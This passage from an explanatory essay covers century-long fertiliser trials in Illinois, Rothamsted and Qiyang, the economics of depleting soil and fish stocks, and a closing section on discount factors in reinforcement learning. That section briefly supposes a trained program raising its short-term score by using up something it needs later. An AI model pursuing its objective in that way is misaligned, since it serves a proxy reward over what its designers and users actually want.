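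In *Comment on "The Myth of Nitrogen Fertilization for Soil Carbon Sequestration"* (2008), Reid accepted that soil carbon had declined and that extra crop remains had done less to prevent the decline than people had hoped. He rejected only the claim that too much nitrogen was responsible. His seems to be the best reading of the Illinois evidence, which gives good reason to doubt that fertiliser builds up carbon in prairie soil but is only weak evidence that fertiliser destroys it.

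*Quantifying Soil Organic Matter Stock Distribution and Origin Following Over a Century* (Nakayama, Masters and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, supports this view. The team sampled the plots in the 145th year of the trial. They compared equal weights of soil instead of equal depths, which matters because a given depth contains more soil when it is tightly packed. According to a summary from CABBI (2026), a bioenergy research centre, the choice of crops made a detectable difference to the carbon stock, but fertiliser and manure did not. Soil under corn, oats and alfalfa had 31 tonnes (32 per cent) more carbon per hectare than soil where corn was grown every year. Soil under corn and soybeans had no such advantage.

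The researchers also used carbon isotopes to distinguish between carbon from corn and carbon from prairie plants. After 145 years of corn, most of the soil carbon was still from the prairie. That old carbon has lasted through more than a century of ploughing, which may help explain why large changes in crop remains had so little effect on the total.

### How deep to dig

Khan and colleagues partly agree with Nafziger and Dunker about the top 15 cm, which both groups measured. Both found slightly more carbon there in fertilised soil under yearly corn than in 1955. But between 30 and 46 cm, Khan and colleagues found that carbon had fallen from 11.8 to 9.5 grams per kilogram. A 15 cm sample covers only a third of the Morrow Plots' topsoil and would miss this decline.

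The deeper figures are also less certain. Each 1955 SAMPLE for a given plot and depth was a mix of at least five cores, and there was only one per plot and depth. Nobody measured how densely the soil was packed that year, so Khan and colleagues estimated it to convert concentrations into tonnes. At the same depth in the neighbouring untreated soil, carbon apparently rose from 11.8 to 13.2 grams per kilogram, with no fertiliser and very small crops. Natural variation in the ground could explain much of the difference between the treated and untreated soil, and the trial has no repeated plots to test this.

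### More than the control, less than at the start

Part of the disagreement arises because fertilised soil can be compared either with unfertilised soil in the same year or with the same soil at an earlier date. A conference abstract by Nafziger and Dunker (2009), also titled *Soil Organic Carbon Trends Over 100 Years in the Morrow Plots*, gives figures that allow both comparisons for land with corn every year. The figures are in grams of carbon per kilogram of soil, for the top 15 cm.

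| Treatment | 1904 | 1955 | 1967 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1 | 14.0 | 14.7 | 14.4 |
| None until 1955, then fertiliser | 21.1 | 14.0 | 15.7 | 16.5 |
| Manure, lime and phosphate from 1904 | 21.5 | 21.7 | 21.5 | 19.4 |

In 2007 the fertilised soil had 15 per cent more carbon than the untreated soil. It had 18 per cent more than in 1955 but 22 per cent less than in 1904. Someone who reported only one of these comparisons could make fertiliser look good or bad for the soil, depending on which they chose.

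Khan and colleagues objected to studies that compare fertilised land only with an unfertilised control. If both soils are losing carbon and the fertilised one is losing it more slowly, such a study reports a gain where there was only a smaller loss. They were right that this comparison cannot show whether the soil is in decline. But a comparison with the past cannot, by itself, show what caused the decline, because the crops, the ploughing and the handling of stalks may also have changed. Finding out what fertiliser did requires an unfertilised control over the same period.

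Powlson, Jenkinson and four colleagues, including Poulton and Glendining of the Broadbalk studies, argued for using controls in *Comments on 'Synthetic nitrogen fertilizers deplete soil nitrogen'* (2010). Much of the apparent conflict between the Illinois and Rothamsted results disappears once it is clear what the fertilised soil is being compared with. On both Broadbalk and the Morrow plot with yearly corn, fertilised soil has more carbon near the surface than untreated soil. Broadbalk's untreated strip has stayed near its 1843 level, so the extra carbon in the fertilised soil is mostly a gain. The untreated Morrow soil lost a third of its carbon between 1904 and 1955, so fertilised soil there could have much more carbon than the untreated soil and still have far less than it once did.

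Even on Broadbalk, whether soil carbon rose or fell can depend on the starting date. Khan and colleagues report that soil carbon in a strip given 144 kg of nitrogen fell from about 37 tonnes per hectare in 1881 to 32 in 1980. But the strip held an estimated 29 tonnes in 1843, so it gained about 3 tonnes over the longer period.

No one knows how much carbon the soil of the Morrow Plots held in 1876, since the first samples date from 1904. Scientists have used the grass border around the plots, which staff sampled in 1944, as a substitute. The USDA Natural Resources Conservation Service's *Long-Term Agricultural Management Effects on Soil Carbon* (2001) gives 37.8 tons of carbon per acre for the border's eastern side and 32.0 for its western side. Untreated land planted with corn every year had 16.6 tons, less than half the border's average. Manured land in the three-crop rotation had 31.2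 tons, about 89 per cent of that average.

The Conservation Service concluded that even the best management had substantially degraded the soil. Comparison with the eastern border supports this, but the well-managed land had almost as much carbon as the western border. The border also may not represent the original prairie well, because at least some of it had probably grown crops before the university sowed grass there in 1903. If so, the original soil may have been richer than the soil in either border.

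### How quickly yields came back

By 1955, the untreated land planted with corn every year had gone 79 years without fertiliser or manure. Staff then began fertilising part of it, and by 1956 an agronomist had reported yield increases of as much as 140 per cent. The Agricultural Experiment Station found that the newly fertilised plots soon yielded nearly as much as plots that had received manure for half a century before getting the same fertiliser.

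The soil's carbon recovered much more slowly. In the top 15 cm, it rose by 1.7 grams per kilogram in the first twelve years and by only 0.8 in the next forty. At the later rate, it would take more than two centuries to return to its 1904 level. The crops had mainly lacked nutrients, which staff could supply as fertilizer, but organic matter had to build up from what the crops left behind.

This quick recovery also depended on the topsoil still being there. The Morrow Plots slope only about 0.75 per cent and still have a deep layer of soil that stores water well, so crops there rarely suffer badly from drought. On a hillside where erosion has removed that layer, fertiliser could replace the lost nutrients but not the depth of soil that holds roots and water.

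## Can an input that raises yields end by destroying them?

Nitrogen fertiliser eventually destroyed yields in a trial at Qiyang, in the southern Chinese province of Hunan. In the first decade, plots that received only nitrogen yielded more than twice as much grain as unfertilised ones. Later they yielded none, while the unfertilised plots still produced a little. The fertiliser had made the soil too acid for wheat and maize. On Broadbalk, old chalk in the soil delayed acidification for about a century, but Qiyang's red soil had no such reserve.

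### Twenty-five years of wheat and maize

A national research station began the trial in 1990 on clay soil with a pH of 5.7, and grows winter wheat and summer maize on the same land every year. Daba and Li (2021) report in *Long-Term Fertilization and Lime-Induced Soil pH Changes Affect Nitrogen Use Efficiency* that each treatment has two plots of 200 square metres. Plots given nitrogen get 150 kg per hectare a year as urea, 30 per cent of it for the wheat and 70 per cent for the maize.

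*Interaction of liming and long-term fertilization increased crop yield and phosphorus use* (Qaswar, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the same nitrogen rate, but *Manure acts as a better fertilizer for increasing crop yields than synthetic* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives 300 kg. All three papers give the same rates for phosphorus and potassium. The discrepancy matters for judging how much nitrogen is safe, because the lower figure is close to a middling rate on Broadbalk and the higher one is nearer to the heavy rate on the Morrow Plots.

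The table sums the wheat and maize yields that Cai and colleagues report, in tonnes per hectare a year. The plots in the fertiliser and manure row received the same total nitrogen as the other fertilised plots, with 70 per cent of it from pig manure.

| Treatment | Grain, 1991–2000 | Grain, 2001–05 | Grain, 2006–15 | Soil pH, 1991–2000 | Soil pH, 2006–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5.75 | 5.75 |
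| Nitrogen | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 4.98 | 4.04 |
| Nitrogen and phosphorus | 4.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 5.05 | 4.30 |
| Nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium | 5.5 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 4.90 | 4.35 |
| Fertiliser and manure | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.7 | 6.04 | 5.88 |

With only two plots per treatment, the early advantage of nitrogen alone over no fertiliser was not statistically significant, but the later reversal was significant for wheat. Daba and Li found no measurable grain in 2011–2018 on unlimed plots given nitrogen alone or nitrogen and potassium. Topsoil pH had fallen as low as 3.8 in the plots given both.

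The unfertilised plots kept producing crops, though poor ones. Qaswar and colleagues report the yields of other treatments in 2012–2018 as percentages above the unfertilised yield, which would be impossible if that yield were zero.

Fully fertilised plots never yielded less than unfertilised ones. Their yield fell by 70 per cent between the first decade and the last, but it was still four times the unfertilised yield. Nitrogen destroyed the crop completely only on plots that lacked phosphorus.

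Even the ruined plots had produced more grain in total by 2015 than the unfertilised ones, about 19 tonnes per hectare compared with 15. At 2006–15 rates, the unfertilised plots would have needed roughly another ten years to catch up. Leaving aside the cost of the urea, someone who cared only about total grain over 25 years would have been right to choose it over no fertiliser, even though the crop eventually failed.

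That person would have done far better with fertiliser and manure, which had the highest yields in the table from the start. Besides preventing acidity, however, the manure more than tripled the total supply of phosphorus and more than doubled that of potassium, compared with full fertiliser alone.

### From urea to aluminium

Hydrogen ions make soil acidic, and each one-unit drop in pH means a tenfold increase in their concentration. On the plots given only nitrogen, pH fell from 5.7 to 4.04, so the concentration rose to about 45 times its earlier level.

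Microbes produce acid as they convert the nitrogen to nitrate, and how much acid remains depends on whether roots absorb the nitrate or rain washes it away. *Effects of Long-Term Application of Nitrogen Fertilizer on Soil Acidification and Biological Properties in China*, a meta-analysis, sets out the balance for organic nitrogen, and the same balance applies to urea. Turning one atom of nitrogen into ammonium uses up one hydrogen ion, and turning the ammonium into nitrate releases two. A root that absorbs the nitrate uses up the remaining ion, leaving no net change, but if rain washes the nitrate out of the soil, that ion stays behind.

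This loss is likely at Qiyang because the site's annual rainfall of about 1,290 mm is concentrated between April and June, and staff apply most of the nitrogen just before they sow maize in April.

*The contribution of natural and anthropogenic causes to soil acidification rates* (Zhu, Ros and colleagues, 2024) explains that nitrate, which has a negative charge, carries positively charged calcium and magnesium down through the soil with it. Hydrogen takes their place on the surfaces of the clay. A soil like this neutralises acid mainly with calcium and magnesium, so it becomes less able to resist further acidification as it grows more acid. Harvests also remove calcium, magnesium and potassium, and roots release hydrogen ions as they take these up.

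Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Quantitative Analysis of Driving-Factors of Soil Acidification in Qiyang County, Hunan Province* that nitrogen accounted for 66.5 per cent of the acid across the county, including its forests. They attributed 33 per cent to the uptake of calcium and similar nutrients, and only 0.5 per cent to acid rain and other deposition.

Aluminium held in clay minerals dissolves when soil pH falls below about 5. The dissolved aluminium stunts roots and binds phosphorus into forms that plants can't easily use. Qiu, Kuai and colleagues (2024) sampled soils at 18 places in the county and found that, in dryland fields, the amount of aluminium that roots can encounter began to rise quickly once pH fell below 5.78. The trial's soil was slightly below that level, at pH 5.7, when the trial began.

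Two comparisons support blaming nitrogen. *Crop Yield and Soil Responses to Long-Term Fertilization on a Red Soil* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2009) reports that yield and pH declined over the first 15 years in all but two treatments: phosphorus and potassium without nitrogen, and full fertiliser with manure.

The harvest failed completely where strong acidity and a severe shortage of phosphorus occurred together. Neither condition alone explains this. By 2006–15 the plots given nitrogen and phosphorus were nearly as acidic as those given nitrogen alone, but they still produced 0.9 tonnes. The unfertilised soil was as short of phosphorus as the soil given only nitrogen, and it also produced a crop.

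The shortage of phosphorus probably made the acidity worse too. A stunted crop absorbs less nitrate, which leaves more for the rain to wash out. *Impacts of long-term excessive nitrogen fertilization and sugarcane leaf mulching and returning*, by Huang, Sun and colleagues, reports something similar from a long-term trial in Guangxi, south-west of Hunan. The sugarcane there used little of the extra nitrogen, and the surplus made the soil more acidic.

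### What lime restored

In 2010 staff split each fertilised plot in the lime test in half. They spread quicklime on one half, 2.55 tonnes per hectare at first and another 1.5 tonnes in 2014, and kept the fertiliser the same on both.

Daba and Li found that, with full fertiliser, wheat yields in 2011–2018 were 236 per cent higher on the limed half (about 1.8 tonnes per hectare instead of 0.5), and maize yields were 151 per cent higher. Percentages from Qaswar and colleagues for 2012–2018 imply a smaller wheat gain of about 150 per cent. By either account, lime more than doubled the yield of both crops.

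This is the most convincing comparison in the trial, because the two halves had the same soil and treatment for twenty years. But there were only two plots per treatment. Qaswar and colleagues counted extra samples from one of the original plots as a third plot, which they acknowledge makes it easier to mistake chance for a real effect.

The soil changed as the chemistry predicts. Without lime, soil with full fertiliser held about 16 times as much exchangeable aluminium as unfertilised soil, and with lime it held about five times as much. The plots that had stopped producing grain produced it again once they were limed, though they yielded less than limed plots that received phosphorus.

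So the damage was largely reversible, but recovery was incomplete. Limed wheat with full fertiliser yielded roughly 12 per cent less than the same treatment averaged in 1991–2010, a period that already included years of decline. Lime also works slowly below the depth where staff mix it in. On the plots without phosphorus, the pH 20 to 40 cm down was still only about 4.2.

A pot experiment with soil from Qiyang suggests that some of the harm from soil acidity remains after the acidity is corrected. Mei, Gao and colleagues (2016) adjusted batches of soil to pH values between 4.0 and 5.2, limed half of each batch to pH 6.0, and grew wheat for 80 days. Lime helped in every case, but even at the same final pH, wheat grew less in limed soil that had started out more acid. Eighty days may have been too short for the worst soil to recover.

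*Responses of crop yield, apparent potassium balance, and soil potassium status*, a paper on a long-term experiment that also began in 1990, reports that lime raised yields but lowered the soil's exchangeable potassium because the larger crops took up more of it. A farmer who limes acidic soil may therefore need to buy more potassium.

Preventing the problem takes little lime. If each atom of nitrogen lost as nitrate leaves one hydrogen ion behind, neutralising the acid from each kilogram of lost nitrogen takes about 2 kg of pure quicklime. Even if all of a yearly 150 kg nitrogen dressing washed away, about 300 kg of quicklime a year would neutralise this acid. Harvests add more acid, so the full requirement would be somewhat higher.

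### Good soil tests on failing land

Several common measures of soil fertility improved on the fully fertilised plots while yields collapsed. Between 1990 and 2006–15, phosphorus readily available to plants rose from 14 to 48 mg per kilogram of soil, and available potassium rose from 104 to 201 mg. Total nitrogen barely changed.

Organic carbon would have been no better as a warning, because someone who tracked only carbon at Qiyang would have concluded that the land was improving. Cai and colleagues estimated that the fully fertilised plots received about three times as much carbon from crop remains as they needed to maintain their stock. Abdelaziz, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied the same combinations of fertiliser and lime on upland red soil and found 43 per cent more carbon under full fertiliser than under none (*Chemical fertilizer and liming-induced changes in aluminum, iron oxides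 and soil organic*). In Illinois, by contrast, researchers argued for years over whether fertiliser depletes soil carbon.

Part of the phosphorus reserve may have built up because the crops were failing. Fertiliser added more phosphorus each year, while the crops removed less and less of it. The soil had plenty of phosphorus, but the wheat and maize were in too poor a condition to use it. Qaswar and colleagues found that each kilogram of phosphorus fertiliser produced 66 kg of extra crop without lime and 188 kg with it.

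The soil was losing its capacity to resist acidity, and a cheap pH test would have revealed this early. On the fully fertilised plots, pH already averaged 4.9 in the first decade, before most of the fall in yield. Harvests were a less consistent signal. Zhou and colleagues' averages for the trial show that wheat yields fell by half between 1990–95 and 1996–2000. Maize yields fell by only 4 per cent, so a farmer growing only maize would have had little reason to worry.

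Adding a soil measure to a yield target therefore protects the land only if it is the right measure. People who design objectives for AI systems face the same difficulty.

### How common are falling yields?

Qiyang is an extreme case, even within southern China. Zhu and colleagues calculated the sources of acid at 13 long-term trials in the region, six of them on soil that contains natural lime. At those six, and in flooded rice fields on other soils, most of the acid came naturally from carbon dioxide dissolving in soil water and the resulting bicarbonate washing out. The lime in the six soils neutralised the acid with little or no fall in pH. Nitrogen was the main source of acid only for dryland crops on soil without natural lime, as at Qiyang.

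About 47 per cent of China's cropland is acidic, with a pH below 6.5, and 15 per cent of that land is below 5.5, where acidity may reduce yields. Zhu (2024), in *Impacts of management, climate and soil properties on nitrogen use efficiency*, cites a projection that cereal yields will fall by 4 to 24 per cent between 2010 and 2050 if pH drops by about one unit and farmers take no countermeasures. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigation strategies for soil acidification based on optimal nitrogen management*, recommend applying lime or similar materials where pH is below 5.5. Where it is between 5.5 and 6.5, they recommend slowing the fall in pH, partly through better use of nitrogen.

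A survey of many trials tells us more about yields in general than any single trial. *How extensive are yield declines in long-term rice-wheat experiments in Asia?* (2002) covers 33 trials of rice-wheat rotation in South Asia and China. The results below are for plots that received the recommended amounts of nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium.

| Yield trend | Rice | Wheat |
|---|---|---|
| Significant decline | 22% | 6% |
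| Stagnation | 72% | 85% |
| Remainder, presumably rising | 6% | 9% |

Rice yields thus fell in about seven of the 33 trials and wheat yields in about two. Declines were uncommon, and these figures provide no evidence that crop failure like Qiyang's is a normal result of using fertiliser. But stagnant yields are less reassuring than they seem. Fisher's work on Broadbalk showed that the weather can hide a real decline for decades, so a trial may show no significant trend because it has not run for long enough. Better varieties may also have offset some losses in the soil, as they did in Illinois.

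The causes of decline varied from place to place, and some had nothing to do with the soil, such as late planting, less sunshine and warmer nights. The most common seemed to be a potassium shortage. In more than 90 per cent of the trials, the fertiliser supplied too little potassium to replace what left the field. Even plots under recommended treatment were usually using up the soil's potassium reserve, though most had not yet lost measurable yield.

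## When does it pay to run the soil down, and would valuing the future more prevent it?

Letting the soil's potassium run down, as happened in most of the Asian rice-wheat trials, can be a reasonable choice. Potassium in the soil brings in no money until a crop needs it, and a farmer who saves on fertiliser can spend the money on something else. Economists have a rule for how much of a stock is worth keeping, and it depends only partly on how much the owner values the future.

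### How much of a stock to keep

The simplest version of the rule comes from fisheries, where the stock itself is the product. Let *S* be the stock in some year, *F*(*S*) its natural growth that year, and *h* the amount that the owner harvests. Then

next year's stock = *S* + *F*(*S*) − *h*

The owner wants the largest discounted sum of harvests, *h*₀ + γ*h*₁ + γ²*h*₂ + … We assume for now that every unit sells for the same price and costs nothing to harvest.

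If the owner leaves one more unit in place this year and takes it next year instead, the cost is one unit of harvest now. Next year's harvest can include that unit plus the extra growth it caused, which is *F*′(*S*), the slope of the growth curve. Today, this later harvest counts for γ(1 + *F*′(*S*)). If that is more than 1, waiting pays, and if it is less than 1, harvesting now pays. At the best stock the two are equal, so

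*F*′(*S*) = (1 − γ)/γ = δ

Here δ (delta) is the discount rate, which expresses the same preference as γ, but as an interest rate. The owner treats the stock like a savings account and leaves a unit in it only if that unit earns at least δ.

A common model of biological growth is *F*(*S*) = *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*), where *r* is the growth rate of a very small stock and *K* is the size at which growth stops. Its slope is *r*(1 − 2*S*/*K*). Setting this equal to δ gives the stock worth keeping:

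*S*\* = (*K*/2)(1 − δ/*r*)

The table works this out for a stock with *r* = 0.04 a year.

| γ per year | δ per year | Stock kept (% of *K*) | Yearly harvest afterwards (% of *K*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 37 | 0.94 |
| 0.97 | 3.1% | 11 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 5.3% | 0 | 0 |

The first row gives the largest harvest that can continue forever. It maximises the average harvest, because an endless undiscounted sum is infinite. With γ at 0.99, the owner reduces the stock from 50 to 37 per cent of *K*. This yields a one-off harvest equal to twelve ordinary years' worth, and each later harvest is only about 6 per cent smaller.

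With γ at 0.95, an owner who starts with a full stock does best to take all of it at once. Taking half and then living off the growth would bring in 0.5*K* immediately and later harvests worth 0.19*K* today, which together are less than *K*. This is true even if the owner expects to live forever and understands the stock perfectly, because the stock never grows faster than 4 per cent a year and an owner with this γ requires a return of 5.3 per cent.

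*Harvesting the Commons* (Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger, 2016) gives the same condition for a group. Depleting a resource is in the group's collective interest when *r* is less than δ. When *r* is greater than δ, people harvesting independently may still ruin the resource, but not because they are impatient.

### When the stock also helps the crop

Farmers sell grain rather than soil, so they value soil mainly because it raises yields or lowers costs. This adds a term to the rule:

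*F*′(*S*) + π<sub>S</sub>/π<sub>h</sub> = δ

Here π<sub>h</sub> is the profit from taking one more unit from the stock, and π<sub>S</sub> is how much a year's profit rises if the stock is one unit larger and the owner takes the same amount.

For soil carbon, only the second term can justify keeping an extra tonne. In the *I*/*k* model used for Broadbalk, yearly growth is *I* − *kS*, so its slope is −*k*, which means an extra tonne slowly decays and produces no more carbon. If *k* is 2 per cent, a farmer with γ at 0.99 should keep an extra tonne only if it returns at least 3 per cent a year on the profit given up to keep it. With γ at 0.95 the required return is about 7 per cent, and even with γ at 1 it is 2 per cent. Where fertiliser can replace most of what the carbon does for the crop, as on Broadbalk, the return may be lower than that.

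The USDA Economic Research Service describes a model that applies this kind of reasoning to corn on nine soils in the north-central United States. Each year the farmer chooses how much fertiliser to apply and how much crop residue to leave to protect against erosion. The best plan still allowed some erosion, which usually cost less than a dollar per acre per year. On the worst soil, losing the last inch the researchers studied cost 0.16 per cent of the land's value each year.

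For one Illinois soil, the Service compared three strategies over 50 years. The short-sighted strategy fixed fertiliser use at the level that maximised the first year's return. Returns fell from about $340 an acre to about $260 as nutrients ran down, then fell further. Under the best strategy, which managed both nutrients and soil depth, returns fell by only 5 per cent, to about $300. Switching from the short-sighted strategy to the best one raised total discounted returns by about 15 per cent, and most of that gain came from managing nutrients rather than protecting soil depth.

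### Can an owner profit from destroying a resource?

Before the 1970s, economists mostly blamed overfishing on competition, since a crew that leaves fish in the sea leaves them for other boats. Colin Clark, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, argued in *Science* in 1973 that a single owner could also overfish. The University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) quotes the argument that such an owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation". In the simple model, this happens only if the stock grows more slowly than the discount rate and the last animals are worth more than they cost to catch.

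Later economists have mainly disputed that second requirement. *Economics of overexploitation revisited* (Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn, 2007) examined four fisheries, including one for orange roughy, a slow-growing, long-lived fish. In all four, the most profitable stock was larger than the one that gives the largest sustained catch. Plentiful fish are cheaper to catch, and at the target abundance boats needed 20 to 30 per cent less effort for about the same catch. As fish become scarce, fishing loses money before the last ones are gone.

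Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010), in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, replied that the fear of extinction under private ownership was still justified. The two sides eventually narrowed the question to how quickly costs rise. Suppose the catch is proportional to *E*<sup>a</sup>*S*<sup>b</sup>, where *E* is fishing effort and *S* is the size of the fish stock. Clark showed that extinction never pays if *a* + *b* is greater than 1. If the sum is 1 or less, extinction pays at some combinations of price, cost and discount rate. Grafton's group had estimated a sum of 1 for one of the fisheries it studied. Fish that swim in dense schools are most at risk, because boats can find them easily even when few remain.

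Thin soil washes away as easily as deep soil, so it lacks the protection that scattered fish get from being more expensive to catch. Farmers have more reason to protect soil as it thins only if the remaining soil becomes more valuable, which doesn't happen everywhere. On four of the nine soils in the USDA model, each inch lost did more damage than the one before. On three others, the damage eventually slowed. On one of those three, a South Dakota soil, erosion cost 79 cents per acre per year in the middle of the range but 13 cents near the end, so a farmer there has less reason to protect the soil once much of it has gone.

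The amount of a resource left at the start can matter more than the discount rate. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, considered a species that dies out if its population falls below some minimum. Just above that minimum, the population grows so slowly that the owner would wait a very long time for a worthwhile harvest. If the remaining animals are still worth catching, then for any discount rate, however low, it pays to catch them all now if the stock starts close enough to the minimum. A more patient owner would have avoided depleting the stock that far, but becoming more patient afterwards may not reverse the decline.

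### Do farmers lose more soil than society should?

In *An Economic Model of Soil Conservation*, McConnell (1983) argued that under most institutional arrangements, private farmers lose soil at the rate that is best for society. The argument covers only the loss of the soil itself, and McConnell accepted that governments should act where erosion causes significant pollution.

Farmers in this model maximise their discounted profits over a planning period plus the price of the farm at the end of it. In a similar model in Saliba's *Soil Productivity and Farmers' Erosion Control Incentives*, an extra centimetre of soil in the last year is worth whatever it adds to the market value of the land.

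Suppose a grass strip costs $100 per hectare and raises income by $10 a year forever, starting next year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, that income is worth $200 today. An owner who sells the land after a year collects $10 and, if buyers recognise the benefit, gets $200 more for the land. A tenant with five years left on the lease collects income worth only $43 today, and so would lose money on the strip.

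Coxhead (1995), in *Economic Modeling of Land Degradation in Developing Countries*, points out that McConnell's result depends on efficient markets for land and credit. Without them, tenants may ignore what happens to the soil after their lease ends, and farmers who cannot borrow may discount the future at more than the market rate. Even with perfect markets, the result shows only that farmers make the same choices as a society that discounts at the market rate. Someone who thinks that rate is unfair to future generations could accept the model and still want less erosion.

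#### Tenants

Farmers rent about 40 per cent of the farmland in the 48 contiguous American states (Szmurlo and Burnett, 2024, *Land Tenure and the Adoption of Conservation Practices*). If short leases lead farmers to plan less far ahead, conservation practices should be less common on rented land, especially those that are slow to bring benefits.

The USDA Economic Research Service reports mixed results from surveys of 941 corn growers in 1996 and 1,417 soybean growers in 1997. Corn growers who rented were less likely than owners to use contour farming, strip cropping or grassed waterways, which take years to pay for themselves. Soybean growers showed no such difference. Corn growers who paid cash rent also used less conservation tillage, but those who paid with a share of the crop behaved much like owners.

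Newer data show smaller differences between owned and rented land. *Farmland rental and conservation practice adoption* (Burnett, Szmurlo and Callahan, 2024) used surveys from 2011 to 2021 covering five crops and found little systematic difference between owned and cash-rented fields. Agri-Pulse's *USDA study little variation between owners, renters in land conservation* reports that farmers who paid rent with a share of the crop did use fewer cover crops, which protect the soil between harvests. DTN's *Farmland Leases Benefit Environment* (2022) describes another study, in which full-time farmers had cover crops on 7 per cent of the land they owned and 3 per cent of the land they rented. No-till, however, was more common on rented land. It often saves labour and fuel immediately, although it was slow to pay off on the Michigan plots.

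Landlords may make up for some of what their tenants neglect. A lease cannot easily specify how gently a tenant must treat the soil, but a landlord can build a terrace. In *Tenancy and Soil Conservation in Market Equilibrium*, Lichtenberg (2001) found that rented land received more investment in the kinds of conservation that a contract can cover.

These surveys recorded what farmers did, not what happened to the soil, and the land that owners rent out may differ from the land they farm themselves. Even so, tenancy in the United States seems to do less harm than the grass-strip example suggests. Many tenants may expect to keep renting the same land, and so plan beyond the end of the written lease.

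#### Land prices

An owner has a financial reason to save soil for the next owner only if buyers pay for it. *An Hedonic Study of the effects of erosion control* (Palmquist and Danielson, 1989) reports that one study found land prices reflected topsoil depth, susceptibility to erosion and pH in the expected directions. It also reports that two others had mixed results and generally concluded that erosion did not predictably affect prices.

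Those two studies do not prove that buyers ignore soil. If a year of erosion reduces the value of land by a small fraction of 1 per cent, as in the USDA model, the effect would be hard to detect among the other influences on a farm's price. Buyers also have to know what to measure. At Qiyang, a buyer who tested for phosphorus, potassium and carbon would have paid a good price for land that was about to fail.

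#### Poverty

A family that needs this year's whole harvest to eat cannot leave land unsown, however much it values the future. Coxhead describes a model of herders who cannot get credit or insurance. When their pasture deteriorates, they need more animals to survive, so they enlarge their herds and wear the pasture out faster.

The evidence does not show that poverty generally leads farmers to run their soil down. Land is some families' only asset besides their labour, which gives them a strong reason to look after it. The USDA Economic Research Service cites research from Machakos in Kenya, where terraces were widespread even without government incentives. In El Salvador, neither insecure tenure nor lack of credit significantly limited conservation, though the data were too limited to determine the effect of poverty itself.

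Eaton (1996), in *The Economics of soil erosion*, simulated small farms in Malawi and found that few conservation measures would attract their owners, mainly because the land produced so little. Preventing a 10 per cent loss is worth less on a small harvest than on a large one, so even a patient farmer might decide against building a terrace.

#### Uncertainty

In the model as Coxhead sets it out, farmers know how technology and prices will develop. Real farmers have to guess, and recent experience can mislead them. Taylor and Young report in *The Influence of Technological Progress on the Long Run Farm Level Economics* that yields in the Palouse, a hilly wheat region of Washington and Idaho, doubled between the 1930s and the 1970s while topsoil kept eroding. A farmer there might have concluded that better technology would always make up for lost soil.

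But between the 1950s and the 1970s, technology there raised yields about 60 per cent more on deep topsoil than on eroded topsoil, so losing soil also meant losing part of every later improvement. Even after allowing for this, Taylor and Young found that conservation tillage could compete with ordinary tillage only if researchers raised its yields to match.

Uncertainty also gives owners a reason to wait before doing something they cannot undo. Fraser, Roberts and Brock (2023), in *The economics of species extinction*, give the example of a wetland that turns out to be more valuable than its owner thought. An owner who kept it can still drain it later, but restoring a drained wetland is expensive. The same reasoning applies to topsoil, but much less to phosphorus, which a farmer can buy back at any time.

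McConnell's argument therefore seems roughly right where owners farm their own land, credit is easy to get and soil damage is visible. It is weakest where farmers cannot borrow or the damage is hard to see, and it does little to reassure anyone who rejects the market's discount rate.

### Discount factors in AI training

Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of discounted sum, but applies γ to each step instead of each year. If a program makes one decision a day, a γ of 0.99 gives a reward one year away a weight of 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.03. A program with this γ would keep nothing of a stock that grows by at most 4 per cent a year, even if it made only one decision every three months. To match a yearly γ of 0.99, a program that acts daily needs a γ of about 0.99997.

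Engineers often avoid values of γ this close to 1 because they make learning harder. A standard method estimates how good a situation is by adding the immediate reward to γ times the estimated value of the next situation. It repeats this until the estimates settle, but each pass is only guaranteed to shrink the largest error to γ times its previous size. Reducing an error a hundredfold can take about 44 passes when γ is 0.9, about 460 when it is 0.99, and more than 150,000 when it is 0.99997.

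Small mistakes also add up to more over a longer horizon. If a program overestimates every reward by 0.1, its estimate of the discounted total is too high by 1 when γ is 0.9 and by 10 when γ is 0.99. Random variation in rewards accumulates too, so the program needs more data to tell a good action from a lucky one.

For these reasons, the γ used in training is often a poor guide to what the designers want. They may train a game-playing program with γ at 0.99 and then judge it by its undiscounted total score. This works well if the moves that help in the next hundred steps also help in the long run, but it fails when the program can raise its score for a hundred steps by using up something it will need after a thousand.

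One alternative is to drop γ and maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited future. In the harvest example, a program with this objective would keep the stock at 50 per cent of *K* whether it acted daily or yearly. The proceeds of emptying the stock would add nothing to the average, because a single gain averaged over unlimited time is zero.

For the same reason, any loss that eventually ends has no effect on the average. A program that wasted a century and then harvested sustainably would score as well as one that harvested sustainably from the start. If the stock cannot regrow, like ore in a mine, every plan has an average of zero, so the objective cannot be used to choose between them. Learning by trial and error is also risky with this objective, since a program that exhausts the stock while experimenting may never be able to use what it has learned.

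### What a larger γ would change

A larger γ helps when the owner really is impatient. In the harvest example, increasing it from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the stock worth keeping from zero to 37 per cent of *K*. A larger γ has less effect on a stock like soil carbon, which decays and is worth maintaining only if the better crops justify it.

The extra patience also has to apply to the near future. *Optimal harvesting of fish stocks under a time-varying discount rate* examines planners who discount the next few years heavily but the distant future only lightly, as people often do. They run the stock down at first and plan to let it recover later. When the time comes, they have the same reason to put off the recovery again.

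Tenants with short leases have a different problem, which a larger γ does not solve. In the grass-strip example, a tenant who did not discount would still collect only $50 in five years from a strip that cost $100. In the harvest example, if the owner has 20 years and γ is 1, the best plan is to keep the stock at half of *K* until the final year and then take everything, so the owner's patience only delays the depletion.

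The same happens in AI training if each run ends after a fixed number of steps and later rewards don't count. The program then needs either longer runs or an estimate, at the cut-off, of the rewards still to come. This estimate serves the same purpose as the price of land at the end of a lease.

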